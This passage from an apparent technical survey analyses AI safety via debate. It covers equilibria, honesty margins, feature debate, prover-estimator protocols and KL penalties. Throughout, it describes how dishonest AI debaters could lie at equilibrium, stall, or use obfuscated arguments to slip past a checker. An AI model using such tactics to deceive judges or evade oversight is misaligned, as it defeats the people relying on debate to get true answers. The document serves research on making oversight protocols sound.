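The two debaters have the same options, so the value is 0. Any strategy that sometimes uses C earns less than 0 against H, so no optimal strategy uses C. A debater who mixes only H and L, telling the lie with probability *q*, gets 0 against H and L and 0.2(1 − *q*) − *q* against C, which is at least 0 when *q* is at most 1/6. A debater can therefore lie in one debate out of six and still guarantee at least a draw on average, even though C beats the lie every time.

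If the penalty for checking is *k* instead of 0.2, the highest rate of lying at equilibrium is *k*/(1 + *k*). With a penalty of 0.01, lying occurs in at most about one debate in a hundred. With no penalty, C becomes optimal, the honesty margin is 1, and there is no lying at equilibrium.

Lies can also be part of optimal play when refuting them carries no penalty, if the opponent can't refute all of them at once. A small game that von Stengel uses for another purpose illustrates this once we subtract 1 from all its payoffs. The second debater can tell the truth or either of two lies, and the first can prepare a rebuttal to only one of the lies. The truth always draws. A lie loses if the first debater has prepared for it and wins if not. The first debater's only optimal strategy is to prepare for each lie half the time, which gives each lie an expected payoff of 0, the same as the truth. The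 second debater then plays optimally either by always telling the truth or by telling each lie half the time.

Taking turns solves both problems if a debater can recognise a lie when it hears one. The debater can then give the true answer and use the right rebuttal only when the opponent lies. This plan is optimal and limits a liar's payoff to −1. The problems remain if debaters have to prepare in advance, or if an honest debater suspects a lie but can't tell which of many claims contains it.

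### Replacing the argument with a number

The condition is hard to check directly because listing the payoffs of every possible debate is impractical. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, simplify the task with the one-value theorem. In their model, chance first picks a world, such as a photograph or the facts about a city's restaurants. Both debaters know everything about the world, while the judge knows only how likely each world is. The debaters choose their answers simultaneously and then take turns arguing. The judge checks one fact about the world and assigns zero-sum payoffs. The debate returns the answer of the debater with the higher payoff, or one of the two answers at random if they tie.

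Once both debaters have answered, the rest of the debate is itself a zero-sum game with its own value. Both debaters can work out that value in advance, so a single number can replace the argument for each pair of answers. This step depends on zero-sum payoffs, because the argument in a general-sum game could have several equilibria with different payoffs, and so might have no single value.

This leaves a table with one row and one column for each possible answer. If the order of speaking is random and the judge treats both sides alike, swapping the two answers swaps the payoffs, so the game is symmetric. Its value must be 0, because either debater can guarantee any payoff the other can by using the same strategy. Raghavan also proves that both debaters have the same optimal strategies. A debater can then give an answer at equilibrium exactly when no optimal strategy beats it.

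Kovařík and Carey call a debate truth-promoting if it returns a correct answer in every equilibrium. They also define an approximate version, in which the error of the returned answer never exceeds a given amount. By default, the requirement covers every world that could occur and every way an equilibrium debate could go. A weaker version averages over these but still covers every equilibrium. Covering every equilibrium is the right standard for a zero-sum game because each debater gets the same payoff in all of them, and so has no reason to choose an honest equilibrium over a dishonest one. Finding one honest equilibrium therefore shows little about what training will produce.

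### Feature debate

Kovařík and Carey then study a version simple enough to solve, called feature debate. A world is an infinite list of features, each a number from 0 to 1. The question asks for some quantity that depends on the features, also between 0 and 1, and each debater answers with a number. They then take turns revealing one feature at a time, until each has made *N* arguments. Kovařík and Carey rule out lying about a feature, reasoning that the judge would check it and penalise the liar. The judge's final belief is the average value of the quantity given the revealed features, and it doesn't account for the debaters having chosen which ones to reveal. A debater's payoff is the distance from the judge's belief to the opponent's answer, minus the distance to its own.

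The debater with the higher answer wants to raise the judge's belief, and the other wants to lower it. Let *low* be the final belief under best play when the debater who wants a high belief speaks first, and *high* the final belief when that debater speaks second. Speaking last never hurts, so *low* is at most *high*. A coin toss decides who speaks first, so the belief ends at *low* half the time and at *high* half the time. The average distance from an answer *a* to the belief is therefore

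(|*a* − *low*| + |*a* − *high*|)/2.

This average is the same for every answer between *low* and *high*. For an answer outside that interval, it increases by the answer's distance from the interval. A debater's expected payoff is therefore the opponent's distance from the interval minus its own. The optimal answers are exactly those inside the interval, and the honesty margin of a wrong answer outside it is its distance from the interval. The formula in Kovařík and Carey's appendix gives half this payoff, which looks like a mistake, but the optimal answers are the same.

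The true answer, like any other answer, loses if it lies outside the interval. Suppose that the question asks for the average of three independent yes/no features, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. Here they are 1, 1 and 0, so the truth is 2/3. Each debater makes one argument. The debater who wants a high belief reveals a 1, the debater who wants a low belief reveals the 0, and the judge assumes 0.5 for the third feature. The judge's belief is then (1 + 0 + 0.5)/3 = 0.5, whoever speaks first. *Low* and *high* are both 0.5, so the only optimal answer is 0.5. The table shows the first debater's payoff for three of the possible answers.

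| | Second: 1/2 | Second: 2/3 (true) | Second: 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First: 1/2** | 0 | +1/6 | +1/2 |
| **First: 2/3 (true)** | −1/6 | 0 | +1/3 |
| **First: 1** | −1/2 | −1/3 | 0 |

All equilibria return the same wrong answer. The true answer beats a wild exaggeration but loses to 1/2 by 1/6. A more suspicious judge wouldn't do much better. Six of the eight possible worlds contain both a 1 and a 0, and in all six the debaters reveal one of each. The truth is 2/3 in three of those worlds and 1/3 in the other three. If the debaters choose at random between equally useful features, the judge can't tell the two cases apart from what they reveal.

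In other debates the interval is wide, and true and false answers can both be optimal. Suppose that each of three features has a 1 per cent chance of being 1, and the question is whether the number of 1s is odd. In the world where all three are 1, the true answer is 1. After seeing a single 1, the judge is 98 per cent sure that there are no more, so it believes the number is odd. After seeing a second 1, the judge is 99 per cent sure that the number is even. With one argument each, the belief ends near 0.03 if the debater who wants a high belief speaks first and near 0.98 if that debater speaks second. Every answer from 0.03 to 0.98 is optimal, so a debater who answers 0.1 does as well in expectation as one who answers 0.9.

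In a debate like this, when both answers are in the interval, the second debater to speak wins by the difference between the answers. Kovařík and Carey therefore suggest running the debate again with the order reversed. The worst equilibrium error is at least half the width of the interval, so a large change in payoffs means that the debate is probably far from truth-promoting. No change is only weak evidence of honesty, because in the example with features 1, 1 and 0 the order makes no difference and every equilibrium is wrong.

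Kovařík and Carey find a broad class of debates in which the optimal answer is always unique. In these, each argument is an independent piece of evidence for or against a claim, and the judge multiplies the odds by the strength of each argument. Both sides use their strongest arguments first, so the order of speaking doesn't matter. A short debate favours a side with a few strong arguments over one with many weaker ones. Suppose the judge starts at even odds, and ten pieces of evidence each double the odds that the claim is true, while a single piece divides them by eight. All the evidence together gives odds of 1,024 to 8, or a probability of 99 per cent. With one argument each, the odds are 2 to 8, so the only equilibrium answer is 20 per cent. With three each, it is 50 per cent, and it reaches 99 per cent only with ten each.

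Kovařík and Carey prove that feature debate is truth-promoting when each debater can make at least as many arguments as there are relevant features. Either debater can then reveal every relevant feature on its own, so *low* and *high* both equal the truth, and the margin of a wrong answer is the size of its error. In the world with features 1, 1 and 0, two arguments each are enough, because one debater reveals both 1s and the other reveals the 0. If all three features are 1, each debater needs three. With only two each, a debater who wants a low belief can waste its arguments on irrelevant features, which leaves the judge's belief at (1 + 1 + 0.5)/3 = 0.83.

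Being one argument short can lead to the largest possible error. Suppose features can take any value from 0 to 1, and the question is whether *N* + 1 of them are all exactly 1. The judge considers this practically impossible until all of them have been revealed, and a debater who says no never has to help reveal them. So even when the true answer is yes, the only optimal answer is 0. A dishonest debater can also stall by raising a problem that looks serious and takes the opponent a whole round to explain away. The requirement is milder when some features matter much less than others. For example, if each feature matters at most half as much as the one before and each argument reveals one binary digit of a feature, the error after 16 rounds is at most a sixteenth of a bound on how much the answer can vary between worlds.

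Feature debate is too pessimistic in one respect, because its debaters can reveal facts but can't make general claims for the opponent to attack. The 2018 example about counting primes worked because a debater had to commit to such claims. Kovařík and Carey expect such commitments to be critical to debate's success.

### From a correctness proof to payoffs

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, analyse debates that depend on commitments of this kind. In their simplest case, a long procedure could settle a yes/no question, and a person can check any single step. Debater A argues for yes and debater B for no. A writes out the whole procedure, B points to one step, and the judge checks only that step. If the true answer is yes, A can write out a correct procedure and B has no mistake to point to. If it is no, any procedure that ends in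 yes contains a mistake, and B can find it by carrying out the steps. The honest debater therefore always wins.

The 2018 proof assumed that an honest debater could simulate an AI system for exponentially many steps. Here the debate is "doubly efficient" because the honest debater does little more work than the procedure itself requires, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power, and because the number of human judgements stays constant however long the procedure is.

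The proof has the form of two guarantees, with a number *c* above one half and a number *s* below it.

- **Completeness.** If the true answer is yes, A has a strategy that makes the judge say yes with probability at least *c*, whatever B does.
- **Soundness.** If the true answer is no, B has a strategy that keeps this probability at or below *s*, whatever A does.

In an appendix, Brown-Cohen and colleagues restate the guarantees in game-theoretic terms. Each question defines a game in which a strategy is any program that can consult human judgement. A's payoff is the probability that the judge says yes, and B's payoff is one minus that, so the game is equivalent to a zero-sum game. Completeness means that A can guarantee at least *c* when the answer is yes, and soundness means that B can guarantee at least 1 − *s* when it is no. Brown-Cohen and colleagues offer this as a justification for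 training by self-play, since the debater on the correct side can always expect the larger payoff.

The restatement also implies the stronger result that the verdict is correct with probability at least *c* in every equilibrium. If the true answer is yes, A must get at least *c* in every equilibrium, because otherwise A would gain by switching to the honest strategy. A's payoff is the probability that the judge says yes, which is the correct verdict in this case. The same argument works when the answer is no. When each side has a fixed answer to defend, the payoff determines the verdict, so no honesty margin is needed. In Kovařík and Carey's model, by contrast, both debaters choose their answers, and a payoff of 0 is compatible with both giving the same wrong answer.

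Brown-Cohen and colleagues extend the method to uncertain human judgements. At each step, A states the probability that a person would say yes, and the two debaters jointly draw a random answer with that probability, so that neither can rig the draw. If B thinks the stated probability is wrong, B stops the debate, and the judge tests that one step by asking for many human judgements. If the full procedure would reach the right verdict at least two-thirds of the time, and small errors in the probabilities don't change its result much, the honest debater wins with probability at least 3/5. Repeating the debate 101 times and taking the majority verdict raises this to about 98 per cent, but takes 101 times as much work.

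The honesty margin matters again when A has to propose a solution as well as defend it, for example by drafting a contract. If a good solution exists, A can win at least 3/5 of the time by proposing it. If A proposes one that the full procedure would reject at least two-thirds of the time, B can limit A's chance of winning to at most 2/5. B sees the proposal before replying, so B can check the bad proposals carefully and play any optimal strategy against the others. This combined strategy is still optimal, because A wins at most 2/5 of the time with a bad proposal and the value of the game is at least 3/5. The margin is therefore at least 1/5 in the probability of winning, or 0.4 when a win pays +1 and a loss −1. By the condition above, no equilibrium includes such a bad proposal.

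This guarantee depends on a checker that training might not produce. In the version without uncertainty, a debater A who always proposes a correct solution always wins, so B gets nothing whatever it does. Checking every step and never checking are then equally good replies for B, and both are optimal. A wrong proposal always loses to a B that checks every step, which is why no equilibrium contains one, but it wins against a B that never checks. B therefore has no incentive to keep checking while A remains honest, and the relapse into lying that Irving and colleagues described in 2018 could begin this way.

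## Debaters with limited strategies

The proofs so far assume that each debater can use any plan and any random mixture of plans. A trained debater is a program of limited size, so it may be unable to play the mixture that an equilibrium requires. The minimax theorem can then fail, and a debater's payoff may depend on who commits to a strategy first.

### Games without mixing

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first wins if the coins match and the second wins if they differ. The table lists the first player's payoff.

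| | Second: heads | Second: tails |
|---|---|---|
| **First: heads** | +1 | −1 |
| **First: tails** | −1 | +1 |

Either player can guarantee an average of 0 by tossing the coin, so the value of the game is 0. If neither player can randomise, the game has no value. When the first player commits to a side, the second shows the opposite and the first gets −1. When the second player commits, the first copies the choice and gets +1. The two sides of von Neumann's equation are therefore −1 and +1. The game also has no equilibrium, because for every pair of choices the loser would gain by switching.

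Language models randomise when they generate text, but they may not be able to produce the right probabilities. Suppose training only produces players who show heads either 90 or 10 per cent of the time. If the first player commits to 90 per cent, the second replies with 10 per cent. The coins then match 18 per cent of the time, and the first player gets −0.64. If the second player commits before the first, the first player gets +0.64. To restore the value of 0, each side needs to keep both versions of its model and toss a fair coin to decide which one plays.

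The minimax theorem needs strategy sets that are closed under mixing, so that a random choice between two available strategies is itself available. Neural networks of a fixed size generally don't form such a set, because averaging the weights of two networks doesn't average their behaviour. *A Limited-Capacity Minimax Theorem for Non-Convex Games* (2020) proves a version of the theorem for them in three steps. An equilibrium exists if each player may mix several networks, a fairly small mixture comes close to it, and a single larger network can imitate that mixture.

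A standard sampling argument shows why the mixture can be small. Suppose a debater draws *k* plans at random from an optimal mixed strategy and plays one of them, chosen with equal chances. If payoffs lie between −1 and +1 and the opponent has *N* possible replies, some draw of *k* plans guarantees an expected payoff within *e* of the game's value once *k* exceeds 2 ln(*N*)/*e*². For a million replies and *e* = 0.1, that is about 2,800 plans. Squaring the number of replies only doubles the number of plans, but a developer is unlikely to keep thousands of separate debaters. The theorem about networks also assumes that the payoff is linear in the function each network computes, so it does not directly cover a debate with several turns, where a debater's probabilities for successive statements multiply.

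### What limited debaters still have in common

The four inequalities that prove all equilibria have the same payoffs involve only the strategies in those equilibria, so they hold for any strategy sets. If two limited debaters have several equilibria, those equilibria have equal payoffs and are interchangeable.

Debaters with limited strategies may have no equilibrium. At an equilibrium, each debater's strategy guarantees that debater at least the equilibrium payoff, whatever the opponent does, so the payoff is the same whoever commits first. If the payoff depends on who commits first, the game therefore has no equilibrium.

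The size of the gap also limits how close the debaters can get to equilibrium. Let *g* be the difference between the first debater's payoff when it commits second and when it commits first. At an approximate equilibrium with slack *e*, the first debater's payoff is at most *e* below its payoff from committing second and at most *e* above its payoff from committing first, so *g* is at most 2*e*. With the 90/10 players, *g* is 1.28, so *e* is at least 0.64 however long they train within the same strategy sets.

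An equilibrium between limited debaters can also break when one of them learns a new argument. In the earlier debate, the first debater argues A or B and the second prepares a rebuttal to one of them. If the first debater has learned only B, the second always rebuts B, and every debate is a draw. Neither can gain with the strategies it has, so this is an equilibrium, but the first debater's payoff is 0 rather than the full game's value of 1/3. A first debater that learned A would win every debate against this opponent.

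### Infinitely many strategies

Holzman (2024), in *The Minimax Property in Infinite Two-Person Win-Lose Games*, notes that the minimax theorem in its standard form covers finite games. With infinitely many strategies, it can fail even if the players may mix freely. It fails, for example, in the game where each player names a whole number and the larger number wins. The probabilities in any mixed strategy add up to 1, so there is a number large enough to beat the strategy at least 99 per cent of the time, another that beats it at least 99.9 per cent of the time, and so on. An opponent who knows the strategy can name such a number and win almost every time, so whoever commits first can guarantee nothing better than −1.

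A debate would work this way if it had no length limit and the judge favoured whichever side cited more sources. With a limit, both sides cite as many as they can, and the value is 0. Moran (2024), in *A Combinatorial Characterization of Minimax in 0/1 Games*, attributes the game to a story by the humorist Ephraim Kishon and states that its structure is the only obstacle to the minimax theorem in games that end in a win or a loss. The theorem holds if there is a limit on the length of any sequence of strategies in which each beats all those before it, as larger numbers do.

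Games with draws can lack a value for another reason. Suppose each debater divides one hour of preparation between two issues, and whoever has prepared longer on an issue prevails on it. The second debater begins with half an hour of work already done on the second issue. The first debater wins the debate by prevailing on either issue, draws by tying on one and losing the other, and otherwise loses. This is one interpretation of a game that Sion and Wolfe published in 1957. *Finite Approximations of the Sion–Wolfe Game* lists the best strategies. The first debater spends no time, half an hour or the whole hour on the first issue, each with probability 1/3, and guarantees an expected payoff of at least 1/3. The second spends a quarter of an hour, half an hour or the whole hour on that issue, with probabilities 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7, and concedes at most 3/7. Neither can guarantee a better result,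 so the game has no value. This happens because the result changes suddenly when one debater prepares a moment longer than the other. If only whole minutes count, the game is finite and has a value.

Since real debates have a length limit, these infinite games matter less in practice than limits on what debaters can compute.

### Why the prover commits first

A debater with limited computing power may be unable to find the winning reply. Suppose Alice claims that a large number is prime when it is the product of two primes. She splits the range of possible factors into intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob can quickly test whether the number is prime, so he knows that at least one of her claims is false. But to identify a false one, he would have to find a factor, and some encryption relies on how hard that is. He can keep choosing intervals until the debate ends,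 but he will almost certainly miss the factors. Beth Barnes, who ran early debate experiments with people, described this in 2020 as the obfuscated arguments problem.

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) proposes a way to handle arguments that contain a false part neither debater can identify. Alice, the prover, breaks a claim into parts. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each part is to be true, without having to find the false one. If one part in ten is false and neither debater knows which, Bob gives each part a 90 per cent chance of being true. Alice then has to choose a part where his estimate is wrong, and she can't do much better than guess.

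The rewards depend on how much errors in an argument's parts can change its conclusion. An argument has sensitivity ρ if errors of at most ε in the probabilities of the parts change the probability of the conclusion by at most ρε, and it is stable if ρ is small. Suppose a claim counts as true if most of nine published papers support it, and six do. Two of the six would have to be wrong to overturn the claim, so ρ is 6/2 = 3. If an argument needs all nine of its steps, one mistake is enough to overturn it, so ρ is 9.

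The debate breaks the question down *d* times, and the rewards grow by a factor of ρ from one round to the next.

1. Alice answers yes or no, and Bob states the probability that the answer is yes. A random draw with Bob's probability produces a yes or a no. If it matches Alice's answer, she gets 1/ρ^(*d*+1).
2. Alice says whether Bob's latest estimate is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into parts.
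3. Bob estimates how likely the parts are to be true. A random draw from his estimates marks each part true or false, and a rule agreed in advance, such as a majority vote, combines them into a verdict on the claim.
4. If Alice said "too low", she gets the verdict (1 for true, 0 for false) minus Bob's earlier estimate, multiplied by the weight of the round. If she said "too high", she gets the opposite amount, and if she said "about right", she gets nothing. The weight is 1/ρ^*d* in the first of these rounds and 1/ρ in the last.
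5. Alice picks a part, and the debate returns to step 2 with that part as the claim.
6. After *d* rounds, a person judges the remaining claim directly. Alice says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low and is paid as in step 4, but with a weight of 1.

Bob's reward is always the negative of Alice's, so the game is zero-sum.

Bob can't gain by denying a true answer, as a case with ρ = 4 and one breakdown shows. If Bob correctly says that the answer is certainly yes, Alice gets 1/16, or 0.0625, and nothing afterwards. If he says 60 per cent instead, Alice expects only 0.6/16 = 0.0375 from the first draw, but she says that his estimate is too low. If he then tells the truth about the parts, the verdict is certain to be yes, and she gets (1 − 0.6)/4 = 0.1. To stay consistent with 60 per cent, he must be wrong about some part by at least 0.1, because errors grow at most fourfold. Alice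 picks that part and gets at least 0.1 from the human judgement. Either way she expects at least 0.1375 in total, more than if Bob had been honest. More generally, an honest Alice who can answer every part she proposes, and whose argument is stable at each level, gets at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1) on average whatever Bob does.

If Alice lies, the proof constructs estimates for Bob that she can't tell apart from the truth. It starts with a uniform guess and asks whether any test built from Alice's own strategy can distinguish Bob's estimates from the correct answers. If one can, it corrects the estimates in the direction that the test indicates. A low-regret learning rule limits how many corrections this takes, so a Bob not much larger than Alice can play the result. Nobody can run the construction, because it uses the correct answers. It only proves that such a Bob exists, and training has to find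 him. Against him, Alice's average payoff is at most

(share of questions she answers correctly) × 1/ρ^(*d*+1) + *η*,

where *η* is a small allowance that Bob can reduce by using more computing power.

The two guarantees fix the debaters' strategies in different orders. One honest strategy for Alice works against every Bob, but Bob's strategy against a dishonest Alice has to depend on hers, partly because her early moves determine which claims reach the later rounds. If Bob could mix freely over finitely many plans, the minimax theorem would let him replace these separate strategies with a single mixed one. That mixture may be too large for him, so the guarantee is about a Stackelberg equilibrium in which Alice commits first. If Bob committed first, Alice could search for claims that his fixed estimates get wrong, and she might earn more by lying.

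If a Nash equilibrium exists, the same guarantees still make it honest. The argument needs only that, in equilibrium, Alice earns at least what the honest strategy would earn her against Bob's actual play, and at most what Bob's best reply to her actual strategy would allow. With limited strategies, however, a Nash equilibrium may not exist. Approximate Stackelberg equilibria do exist, because a leader can always get arbitrarily close to the best payoff it can guarantee.

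### What the theorem gives in numbers

Suppose ρ is 4, the debate has 5 levels, and the error parameter *ε* in the theorem is 0.05. The honest payoff is 1/4⁶ = 1/4,096, or about 0.000244. This is also the honesty margin, since a prover's payoff falls by about that much for each question it answers wrongly.

Let *w* be the share of questions that Alice answers wrongly. The proof allows her honest payoff to fall by a fraction 2*ε* because of questions where no stable argument is available, so she could have earned at least 0.9/4,096. It sets *η* to *ε*/4,096. If the debaters are within *α* of a Stackelberg equilibrium, then

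0.9/4,096 − *α* ≤ Alice's payoff ≤ (1 − *w*)/4,096 + *η* + *α*.

Multiplying by 4,096 and rearranging gives *w* ≤ 0.1 + 0.05 + 8,192*α*. The theorem requires *α* to be below *ε*/4,096, about 0.000012, so the last term is below 0.1. Therefore *w* is below 0.25, and Alice answers more than 75 per cent of questions correctly.

A slack of 0.000012 is very small for a training run whose rewards can be as large as 1. If Alice's reward typically varied by 0.1 between debates, measuring her average payoff to that precision would take about 67 million debates. Checking every branch would be far more work for arguments with many parts. An argument with 99 parts at each of five levels has about 9.5 billion final claims, so a debate that chose parts at random would find a single mistake about once in 9.5 billion attempts.

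Bob's size is another obstacle. The proof allows it to grow with 1/*η*², which is about 6.7 billion here, and exponentially with the number of parts. Making an argument stable worsens the problem, because the known method adds parts by supporting each claim with many independent pieces of evidence and taking a majority vote, an idea that also goes back to von Neumann. These are worst-case bounds, and a trained Bob might not need to be nearly this large, which researchers have since begun to test with language models.

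The designers corrected their theorems in July 2026. The earlier version called an argument stable if small errors in the parts at least halved by the time they reached the conclusion, and it measured Bob's error on each part given the answers already drawn for earlier parts. The corrected version measures the error in each part's overall probability, which allows for correlated mistakes. For example, Bob might claim a 10 per cent chance that all the parts are false at once. Each part's probability is then off by 0.1, and so is the conclusion's, however many parts support it. The new version therefore lets errors grow by a factor of ρ instead of requiring them to shrink, and it ties the rewards to ρ. Under the old rules, with *ε* at 0.05 and five levels, the honest payoff was less than one ten-trillionth, though for a different class of arguments. The guaranteed accuracy fell from 1 − 4*ε*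 to 1 − 5*ε*, or from 80 to 75 per cent at the same *ε*, and the bound on Bob's size grew.

Barnes commented under Brown-Cohen and Irving's post in 2025 that the original condition excluded any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step. The corrected theorem allows such a proof, but with *q* steps at each level its ρ is *q*, and the honest payoff drops to 1/*q*^(*d*+1). Her larger objection still stands. She had framed the problem as distinguishing honest arguments that look obfuscated from dishonest ones, and the protocol doesn't do this because it gives both a low payoff. Brown-Cohen and Irving accept that nobody knows whether most questions have stable arguments. They consider stability necessary for usefulness but not for safety, since a dishonest debater does badly even without it.

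This lets a developer use Alice's payoff to check training. If she averages 0.9/4,096 and Bob is within the allowed slack of his best reply, the upper bound implies that she answers at least 80 per cent of questions correctly. If Bob is weaker than that, her payoff may be high only because he is missing her lies. Irving also wrote in the comments that Bob must know what Alice knows, for instance because both are copies of one model. A stronger or very different Alice could use arguments that Bob can't assess.

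### When honesty wins against every opponent

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, published in October 2026, presents a protocol that removes the need to fit Bob to Alice. Alice breaks a claim into parts and marks each one true or false, and her marks must support her answer. Bob computes the sensitivity of her stated argument. If it exceeds an agreed limit ρ, she loses at once. Otherwise he picks a part at random, and they repeat this with that part. After *d* rounds, a person checks the last claim, and Alice wins if she marked it correctly.

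The conclusion about the nine papers is wrong only if at least two of the six that Alice marked as supportive are false, so Bob can pick one of the six at random and hit a false one at least a third of the time, without knowing which they are. For other combining rules, he solves a linear program to find probabilities that give him at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false mark, whatever lie Alice has told. This guarantee comes from the same linear programming duality that proves the minimax theorem for finite games. Over *d* levels, Bob catches a wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρ^*d*, or 1/1,024 when ρ is 4 and *d* is 5. At that rate, he would have a 99 per cent chance of catching it at least once in about 4,700 runs. Alice loses the debate if she loses any run, but this rule doesn't harm an honest Alice, who never loses a run provided that she can find a stable argument at each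 level and answer all its parts.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* describes honesty as a dominant strategy, one that does at least as well as any other whatever the opponent does. This is exactly true for an Alice who can defend the right answer, because no strategy can do better than a certain win. For a Bob facing a wrong answer, it is only nearly true. If he happened to know which mark was false, he could catch Alice in the first run, while the recommended strategy may have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of doing so. After thousands of runs, the recommended strategy almost always wins too, so no other strategy can do much better. A Bob facing an honest Alice loses however he plays, so dominance gives him no reason to choose one strategy over another.

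In a game like this, a developer has less need for interchangeable equilibria, because an honest strategy that always wins works against any opponent, including one that is badly trained or has seen the strategy in advance. It doesn't matter who commits first or whether the debaters can use mixed strategies. The zero-sum condition is also less important, because an honest Alice wins every debate whatever Bob's payoffs are.

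The protocol also avoids the problem of a checker who stops checking when there are no lies to catch. Bob's instructions are a fixed calculation that depends only on the structure of Alice's argument, so a developer can program them instead of relying on training to keep Bob checking. The repeated runs also increase the honesty margin. With a payoff of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, a wrong answer lowers Alice's expected payoff by at least 2/1,024 in a single run and by at least 1.98 over 4,700 runs. At an approximate equilibrium with a slack of 0.02, she could then give a wrong answer at most about 2 per cent of the time.

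Many of the human judgements used in the repeated runs are unavoidable if the judge can only answer questions one at a time. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* proves that if every step of an argument has sensitivity at least ρ, a checker needs on the order of ρ^*d* human judgements, even with an honest Bob helping. However the checker chooses which claims to check, there is a set of final claims that would overturn the conclusion but that it would rarely look at. To be right 90 per cent of the time in the example above, it needs at least 819 judgements.

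Alice also cannot reliably win with some correct answers. If the only honest argument she can find for a true answer is a long proof in which every step matters, the proof's sensitivity exceeds the limit, and she loses as soon as she presents it. She could invent a more robust argument with false parts, but Bob might expose it over enough runs. The protocol still prevents wrong answers from winning.

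## Penalties for drifting from a reference model

When developers train a language model on a reward, they usually add a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is usually the same model before this stage of training. Without the penalty, the model may learn to produce meaningless text that scores well. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025) train a model to write instructions in one role and follow them in another, and they rely on this kind of penalty to keep the instruction writer from producing meaningless strings. If developers penalize debaters in this way, the debaters' payoffs no longer add up to zero.

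The usual charge is a KL penalty. If a debater chooses option *i* with probability *xᵢ* and the reference model chooses it with probability *rᵢ*, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or drift for short, is

KL(*x*, *r*) = Σ *xᵢ* ln(*xᵢ*/*rᵢ*),

and the penalty is this number times a weight β. Drift is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree and positive otherwise.

In a game where each debater either engages with the other's flaws or glosses over them, a debater who engages alone wins 0.2 from the other. Suppose the reference model engages 10 per cent of the time. A debater who always engages has a drift of ln(1/0.1), or 2.3. If β is 0.1, the penalty is 0.23, which is more than the 0.18 the debater gains over behaving like the reference model. The best strategy under this penalty is to engage some of the time.

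### One choice each

The best reply has an exact formula when each debater makes a single choice. Let *pᵢ* be the payoff of option *i* against the opponent's strategy, before the penalty. The debater should choose option *i* with probability

*x\*ᵢ* = *rᵢ* exp(*pᵢ*/β) / *S*, where *S* = Σ *rⱼ* exp(*pⱼ*/β).

To check this, take logarithms, which gives *pᵢ* = β ln(*x\*ᵢ*/*rᵢ*) + β ln *S*. Substituting this into the debater's payoff, Σ *xᵢpᵢ* − β KL(*x*, *r*), turns it into

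β ln *S* − β KL(*x*, *x\**).

The first term doesn't depend on what the debater does, and the drift in the second term is zero only when *x* = *x\**, so *x\** is the only best reply.

In the E/G game, E earns 0.2 more than G whatever the opponent does, so at equilibrium each debater's odds of playing E rather than G are (0.1/0.9) × exp(0.2/β).

| Weight β | How often each debater engages | Penalty each debater pays |
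|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 86% | 0.079 |
| 0.1 | 45% | 0.041 |
| 0.2 | 23% | 0.015 |

The payoffs now add up to minus the sum of the two penalties, but each penalty depends on only one debater's strategy, so the game is equivalent to a zero-sum game in which the first debater gets its debate payoff, minus its own penalty, plus the opponent's. The opponent's penalty does not affect the first debater's best reply. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) also uses this fact.

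The penalised game has only one equilibrium. If it had two, (*x*, *y*) and (*x′*, *y′*), they would be interchangeable, so *x* and *x′* would both be best replies to *y*. But *y* has only one best reply, so *x* = *x′*, and the same reasoning gives *y* = *y′*. When the reference is uniform, economists call this equilibrium a quantal response equilibrium, because the players choose better options more often than worse ones, but not always. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) gives the formula for that case, and *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning* (Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues, 2022) extends the theory to other references.

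The single equilibrium under the penalty differs from the one in the original game. At this equilibrium, a debater gains nothing by switching to a plan with reference probability *r*, and switching raises its penalty by at most β ln(1/*r*). Without the penalty, it could therefore gain at most that much by switching. For E in the example, this limit is 0.23 when β is 0.1, and the actual gain is 0.11. For a rebuttal that the reference model would produce once in a billion debates, the limit is 2.07, which is more than the difference between a win and a loss. A debater may therefore almost never use a winning rebuttal because the reference model would hardly ever produce it.

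Lies keep some probability under the penalty. If a lie earns *m* less than an honest plan against the opponent's equilibrium strategy, the odds of choosing the lie over that plan are the reference model's odds multiplied by exp(−*m*/β). With β at 0.1, a shortfall of 0.5 divides the odds by about 150, but a shortfall of 0.05 reduces them by only about 40 per cent. Without the penalty, either shortfall would rule out the lie.

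The penalty can stop two learners' strategies from cycling forever. Sokota and colleagues prove that with a penalty and small enough steps, the latest strategies converge to the penalised equilibrium, with the remaining distance shrinking by at least a constant factor at each step. Perolat, Munos and colleagues (2020), in *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games*, plot the strategies for a version of matching pennies in which one of the two matches pays 10 instead of 1. The strategies circle the equilibrium without a penalty, but settle at a different point when one is added.

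Perolat and colleagues also describe a way to get back to the original equilibrium. The learners solve the penalised game, adopt the solution as the new reference, and repeat. In the E/G game with β at 0.1, each round multiplies the odds of engaging by 7.4, so the debaters engage 45 per cent of the time after one round, 86 per cent after two and 98 per cent after three. Perolat and colleagues prove that the method converges when every equilibrium uses every option, and conjecture that it converges in other cases too. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) applies it to a board game with hidden pieces, using a large neural network. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) describes another way, which is to keep the reference and gradually lower β. Both methods lose some of the penalty's benefit, because they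 hold the debater less and less closely to the model it started as.

### The equilibrium that a small penalty selects

If the original game has several equilibria, a very small penalty chooses among them. Let (*x\**, *y\**) be any equilibrium of the original game, (*x*, *y*) the penalised equilibrium, *z* the first debater's debate payoff and *D* the drift of a strategy. Neither debater gains by switching to its original strategy in the penalised game, so

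*z*(*x\**, *y*) − β*D*(*x\**) ≤ *z*(*x*, *y*) − β*D*(*x*),

−*z*(*x*, *y\**) − β*D*(*y\**) ≤ −*z*(*x*, *y*) − β*D*(*y*).

Adding these gives

*z*(*x\**, *y*) − *z*(*x*, *y\**) ≤ β[*D*(*x\**) + *D*(*y\**) − *D*(*x*) − *D*(*y*)].

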